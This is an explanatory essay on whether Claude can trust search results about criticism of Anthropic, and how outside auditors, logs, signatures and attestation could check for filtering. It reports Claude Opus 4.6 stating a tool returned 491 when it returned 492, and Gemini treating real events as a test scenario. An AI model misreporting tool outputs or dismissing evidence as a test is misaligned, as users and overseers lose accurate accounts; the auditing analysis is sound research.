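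The same model showed a less visible form of the problem in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The writer, who runs a nonfiction newsletter about AI, had Gemini edit an article on recent events. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It kept editing, so someone who didn't open the summary might never have known. One person ran these experiments, though the writer considers most of them easy to repeat.

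If Claude reasoned this way about the auditor's report, it could dismiss the report for being new. It might see a date long after its training data ends and an auditor it has never heard of, and conclude that someone had planted the page to test it. Claude would then disregard the evidence even though the developer had not filtered its search results.

A model can also replace a surprising result without voicing suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced the model's internal computation and found that Claude had already worked out the right answer while reading the question, and that this answer had overridden the tool's output. Signals associated with deception became active only afterward, so the substitution doesn't seem to have been a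 deliberate lie.

Claude gave the correct number, but its account of the tool was false. Anyone relying on Claude to report odd search results would have the same problem, because Claude might describe the results it expected rather than the ones it got, and the user would see no sign of an anomaly.

### When the user has the report and the search doesn't

The Gemini episode ended well because the search tool was accurate and the model trusted it more than the user's screenshots. With a filtered search tool, the same habit would lead to the wrong answer. A user might paste in the auditor's genuine report, and Claude, finding nothing about it online, might call it a forgery.

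Claude can't settle the matter by looking at each text's source label, because those labels are text too. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how models use such labels on 450 small tasks, such as choosing the recipient of an email. They added a statement to each task and varied only whether its source was labeled trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed what the models did in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it.

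The models took the labels into account, but only partly. By the researchers' measure, a conflicting statement from an untrusted source reduced a model's support for the correct action by about half as much as one from a trusted source. A forged report could therefore influence Claude despite a warning label, and a genuine one could lose influence if software labeled it unreliable.

If a user pastes in a report that Claude can't find, the report may be a forgery, the site that published it may be too new for the index, or a filter may have removed it. Claude can summarize what the document claims and tell the user that a search for its title found nothing, but that title searches often fail. It can also ask where the document came from, since the user may have a link, the auditor's contact details or a copy from another source. If Claude said that Anthropic was hiding the report, it would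 be guessing. In the newspaper example, even after five failed searches, that accusation would be wrong about seven times in ten.

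## Checking the pipeline from outside

When a report is missing from its search results, Claude can only guess at the reason. An outside auditor can find out more, because the page must have dropped out at some stage of the search, and records from each stage would show which one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Anthropic's search tool treats critical reports fairly, including the invented report on the stored weights. The audit would have six steps:

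1. Obtain the configuration and prompts, including domain lists, ranking rules, length limits and tool descriptions, with the date of each change.
2. Log the query that the model wrote and the query that the search provider executed.
3. Save the candidate set before the tool filters or reranks it.
4. Save the exact text that the tool inserted into the context window.
5. Compare the records stage by stage to find where each page dropped out.
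6. Repeat the searches with a second search provider.

In the third step, the saved set may look complete even though the provider has already applied the tool's blocklist, as may happen with Anthropic's tool. To catch this, the auditor has to run the query again without the blocklist and compare the two sets.

The second provider helps explain why a page never reached the candidate set. If it returns the weights report and the first provider doesn't, the report is evidently public and open to at least one crawler. That suggests the first provider's index or ranking left it out, but not necessarily because of interference, since providers often return different pages for the same query.

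*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search answers, warns that the same prompt may return different sources at different times. The auditor should therefore run the searches close together, repeat them on several days and save each page immediately. The study's crawler failed to load 36.8% of the cited addresses. It failed on 67.9% of those for forums and question sites and 55.0% of those for social media and blogs, where many hosts block automated visitors. Independent criticism of a company may well appear on such sites.

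### Gaps in the logs

A developer's own log may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that models visited, according to their logs, with the pages they cited. It used about 14,000 answers that people collected in March and April 2025 through LMArena, a site for comparing models. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages and cited five, while OpenAI's GPT-4o search models visited two and cited two.

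The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trimmed GPT-4o's logs to show little more than the cited pages, which would explain why its attribution looks perfect. They found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the log. This supports their suspicion but isn't conclusive, because the model could have cited those pages from memory. Either way, an auditor who treated such a log as complete would have misjudged what the model read.

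Strauss and colleagues want developers to provide a standard record of each search, covering the query, the retrieved pages, the reranking and the citations. Each page would have a stable identifier, and existing logging software could store the record. It would give the auditor most of what they need for the second and third steps, but it wouldn't show whether the tool had cut a crucial sentence unless the developer also kept the inserted text.

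Auditors should treat missing records separately from missing pages. Vohra and colleagues released a format for such checks along with their study of query rewriting. The auditor first lists every search the log should contain and the page each search should return. If a usable list of results lacks that page, the search fails the check. If the list is missing or garbled, the auditor marks the search "unverifiable".

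A pass rate calculated only from the records a developer supplies can be misleading. Suppose the auditor expects records of two searches, but the developer supplies only one, and it passes. The pass rate is 100%, although half the evidence is missing. A developer could therefore get a perfect score by deleting the records of searches that would fail.

### A survival count

With complete records, the auditor can count how many pages survive each stage. Suppose the auditor picks ten reports critical of Anthropic and ten control pages, which are critical reports on rival companies from similar sites, with similar dates and lengths. The queries are the same apart from the company's name. The auditor can check whether a page matches the executed query by reading the page, even if the provider never indexed it. With invented figures, the count might look like this:

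| Stage | Critical reports left | Control pages left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the test | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Match the executed query | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Are in the provider's index | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Pass the filters | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Make the top ten | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Keep their key sentence | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Four control pages remain at the end, but only two critical reports do. The gap arises at the index and the filters, where the critical reports lose one more page than the controls at each stage. Ranking then removes two pages from each group, and shortening one. Ranking keeps a smaller share of the critical reports (three of five, compared with five of seven), but keeping both groups at the same rate would have changed each group's count by less than one page.

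An auditor with only the first and last rows would know that fewer critical reports survived, but not which step removed them. With the full table, the auditor can ask why a filter removed a particular report. The filter might have blocked the report's site because it spread malware after an attack last year. But if someone added the site to a blocklist on the day the report appeared and could give no reason, that would be a serious finding, even though it concerned only one page.

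### How many pages an auditor needs

The totals in the table are not enough to show that the tool treats the two groups differently. If it treated them alike and six of the 20 pages survived by chance, two or fewer of the survivors would be critical reports about 31% of the time. The filter's result is even weaker evidence. It removed one of 13 indexed pages, six of which were critical reports, so a filter that picked a page at random would remove a critical one 46% of the time.

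To tell a survival rate of 20% from one of 40%, the auditor needs about 80 pages in each group. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard approximation is:

pages per group = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.20² ≈ 79

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The two products in parentheses measure how much each group's result varies by chance, and 0.20 is the difference between the rates. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more pages, such as about 350 per group to tell 30% from 40%.

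Even 80 pages may not be enough if they come from only a few sites. If the sample has ten reports from each of eight newspapers, a domain filter would keep or remove all ten from a newspaper together, so the auditor would have only eight independent observations. A narrow subject may also have too few reports to fill the sample.

A large sample can reveal a general tilt against critical reports, but it is poorly suited to finding a single deleted report, because removing one page out of 80 changes the survival rate by just over one percentage point. To detect a single deletion, the auditor has to look up that report in the stage records or read the filter's list.

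### Auditing the prompts

The auditor first reads the instructions that the model receives. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this, which they applied to the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. They judged individual instructions on eight subjects, including truthfulness, privacy and manipulation, and labeled each relevant one as protective of users or problematic. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. A "problematic" label stood only if all three experts agreed.

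They found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the 88 products, or 38.6%. One told the model never to say it was an AI. All but one product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them on all eight subjects. The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, while the dataset section gives 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, so the totals are less certain than the share of products.

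The leaked or disclosed prompts came from six public GitHub collections. Lin and colleagues asked the maintainers how they had gathered the prompts and compared copies of the same prompt. Matching copies are fairly good evidence that the text is accurate, but two collections can contain the same faulty leak. With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could check the prompt in use. The researchers propose that developers submit prompts to independent auditors before deployment, so that outsiders can review them without the prompts becoming public.

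A prompt that does well in such an audit could still bias a search. The researchers found no problematic instructions for Grok 4, although in July 2025 its prompt included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and, for a time, to distrust what third-party sources said about Grok. They may have examined another version or considered those lines acceptable. Their method also excludes instructions that define a product's essential function, which in a search product might include a rule about preferred sources.

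Anthropic did best in the audit, averaging 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. A Claude model took part in the first round, which may have biased the audit, though people reviewed its proposals and could add instructions it had missed.

### Auditing the record of a search

An auditor can also examine a trajectory, the full record of a model's reasoning, searches and results during a task. These records are long, so in *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models could audit them. They collected 1,243 failed trajectories from eight open-weight models, averaging about 65,000 tokens each. Human experts marked the step where each search went wrong, explained why and described a repair.

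SearchAuditor produces three reports on a trajectory: one considers the whole record, one works backward from parts of the question that the answer fails to satisfy, and one follows the search from the beginning. It then weighs the reports against the evidence. With GPT-5.5, it found the right step and cause and proposed an acceptable repair in 32.3% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the best existing method. It found the exact step in 44.9% of cases. Automated audits of this kind can help a human reviewer, but they still don't get the step, cause and repair all right for most failures.

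The diagnoses had some practical value. When the researchers gave the repairs to Kimi K2.6 and let it resume its failed searches on a separate test, it corrected 17.4% of them, compared with 9.4% when it started again without guidance.

Only 22.8% of the original failures were "search coverage gaps", in which the model never looked for or opened the decisive evidence. In 25.0% of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the model had retrieved. If Claude's answer leaves out the weights report, the auditor should therefore check whether Claude received the report before blaming the search tool.

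These figures don't measure how often a search tool hides evidence. SearchAuditor gets only the trajectory and has no web access, so it can't detect a page that a filter removed. The researchers also kept only failures that the experts could explain from the trajectory. If Claude had searched sensibly and a filter had silently removed the weights report, the benchmark would either exclude the case or attribute a coverage gap to Claude. The auditor needs the saved candidate set as well as the trajectory to tell whether a filter removed the report.

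### What each level of access permits

How much of the procedure an auditor can carry out depends on access:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Most queries, the addresses the model consulted, its citations and answers | Why a page is missing, or exactly what text the model received |
| Full logs | Executed queries, candidate sets, filtering, ranking and inserted text | Whether the logs are complete and match the system in use |
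| On-site inspection | Running code, current lists, change records and staff accounts | Whether anything changes after the inspection, or whether someone has deceived the inspectors |

OpenAI's public API shows whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for text within one, and it labels some outside data feeds by subject, such as "oai-weather". But the public documentation describes no way to get the candidate set or the inserted page text. With Anthropic's tool, the auditor can count how many test pages appear in the results. The auditor can also ask Claude to quote the key sentences, which gives a rough idea of whether they reached the model, though Claude may fail to quote text it received.

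Running this test with one query for each of 160 pages on five occasions takes 800 searches, which would cost about $8 at Anthropic's price, before token charges. The auditor can also connect the same Claude model to an independent search tool and compare the answers. The comparison can show which questions to investigate further, but it won't separate the effect of a filter from other differences between the search tools.

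*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months using the API and a small amount of private information, and they largely accept what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months reviewing documents and sampled logs and interviewing staff, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The proposal very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the second.

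The third level gives auditors continuous access over several years and should reveal most concealment. The fourth adds unannounced inspections, hardware checks and logs that reveal tampering, to detect deliberate deception. The proposal calls the third level currently very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but suggests the fourth might be ready by late 2027 with enough investment.

None of the proposal's four risk categories specifically covers whether a model can find criticism of its developer, so an auditor would have to negotiate access to search records separately. But the proposal warns about "configuration drift", in which a company changes the system after an audit or runs a different version for some users. It lists search sources and system prompts among the things that can change. An auditor who tests only a special account could approve settings that ordinary users never get.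 The auditor should also compare the results with random samples of real searches.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, the proposal would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Privacy can be a good reason, since search logs may contain users' medical or personal questions. The company could instead give access to searches the auditor has written, though these wouldn't show whether real users get the same treatment.

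### What would make an audit credible to the model

Even a thorough audit may be weak evidence for Claude, because Claude would probably learn of it through a search tool that Anthropic runs. Published settings, signed web responses and attestation of the running code could each make the findings harder to fake.

If Anthropic published its filters and ranking rules, employees, operators and auditors could publicly contradict a false statement about them. As with published prompts, this would show only what Anthropic says it uses, and publishing a full blocklist could help attackers. Anthropic could instead publish a hash of the list, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits an entry. An auditor who later received the list could confirm that Anthropic hadn't swapped it. But Claude would read the settings, the hash and the auditor's conclusion in its training data,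 system prompt or search results, all of which Anthropic can influence.

#### Signed web responses

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites attach a signed record to each page, including a hash of the page's text at publication. A reader with the publisher's genuine key could confirm that nobody had altered the text since then. This would reveal whether a search tool had changed the weights report's conclusion. It wouldn't prove that the report was honest, and if a filter removed the page, there would be no signature to check.

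Notarized records of encrypted web connections can also prove that a particular server sent a response. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) use these records, which they call Web Proofs, in *VET Your Agent*. They treat the host, the party that runs an AI agent, as an adversary that may alter the agent's inputs or invent its outputs. In their tests, exchanges with Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as direct API calls.

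A Web Proof could show that a search provider sent a particular list of results. But the host can still suppress or delay a response, and Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services work as specified and don't collude with the host. That assumption may fail if the developer is also the search provider, or if the provider applies the developer's blocklist. The proof would then be valid even though the weights report was already missing from the list.

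Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that the API service hash the operator's request and the API's response, then sign the two hashes together. If a gateway secretly added a blocklist to the signed part of the request, the operator's hash of the request would no longer match the signed one. An approved gateway could issue a signed receipt for its change, so any query rewriting there would leave a record.

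Guan states that the signature doesn't rule out hidden prompts or hidden retrieval. Anthropic's hosted search happens behind the API, so Anthropic could sign an accurate record of the request and response while filtering pages in between. The signature would still make it hard for the company to deny having sent that response.

#### Attestation of the running code

Attestation can show which program handled a search. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer isolated from the machine's other software. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs a statement containing that hash. An auditor can calculate a hash from the published source code and check whether the two match.

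*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's behavior or answers. The signed statement also covered the user's input and the agent's response. In simulated attacks, the check caught every change to the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response. Running the system this way increased response times by 34% on average.

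A developer could use the same method for a public program that filters and shortens search results. The auditor would then know that this program had run, but not that its rules were fair. In the guardrail study, one genuine safety filter identified only 54% of the unsafe examples. The program may also call an outside search service, and Jin and colleagues let the person checking the proof decide whether to trust that service. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) similarly points out that someone who controls the environment can give a program fabricated search results, and its proof of computation will still be valid.

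*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) says that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so an auditor still has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the program being run. If the code is secret, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the hash alone about what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution in which a language model inspects the secret code inside a protected environment and issues a report tied to the code's hash. Users would then have to trust the model's judgment.

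A blocklist may also fall outside the attested hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the hash covers a system's initial code and configuration. If the program later downloads a new blocklist, the hash won't reveal the change unless the program records it separately. The strength of the evidence also depends on the hardware maker and on the auditor having an up-to-date reference copy.

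#### The last step to the model

An attested search tool could convince an auditor that Anthropic had not filtered anything unfairly. The auditor might publish that finding with a valid signature, and Claude might find it. But Claude would probably need an outside tool to check that signature, or any signature on a web page, a difficulty that Redwood Research raised. If Anthropic ran the tool, Anthropic's servers could insert "signature valid" whether or not anyone had checked. Remembering the auditor's public key from training would protect Claude against a false key supplied later, but Anthropic also chose the training data and could have included a false key in it.

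An operator could provide a second route by running its own search and passing the audit to Claude. Anthropic would still run the model, but to hide the audit it would have to alter text that the operator had a copy of. The operator could ask Claude to quote the passage and compare the quote with its copy. This would expose a crude alteration, but software that altered the passage before it reached Claude could also restore the original words in Claude's answer.

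The auditor could make missing reports easier to notice by numbering them and announcing a publication schedule before Claude's training data ends. Claude could then search for each report by number, even those published after its training. If it found reports 1 to 6 and 8, it would have a specific reason to look into report 7. The auditor might have canceled that report, so Claude could ask the user to contact the auditor directly.
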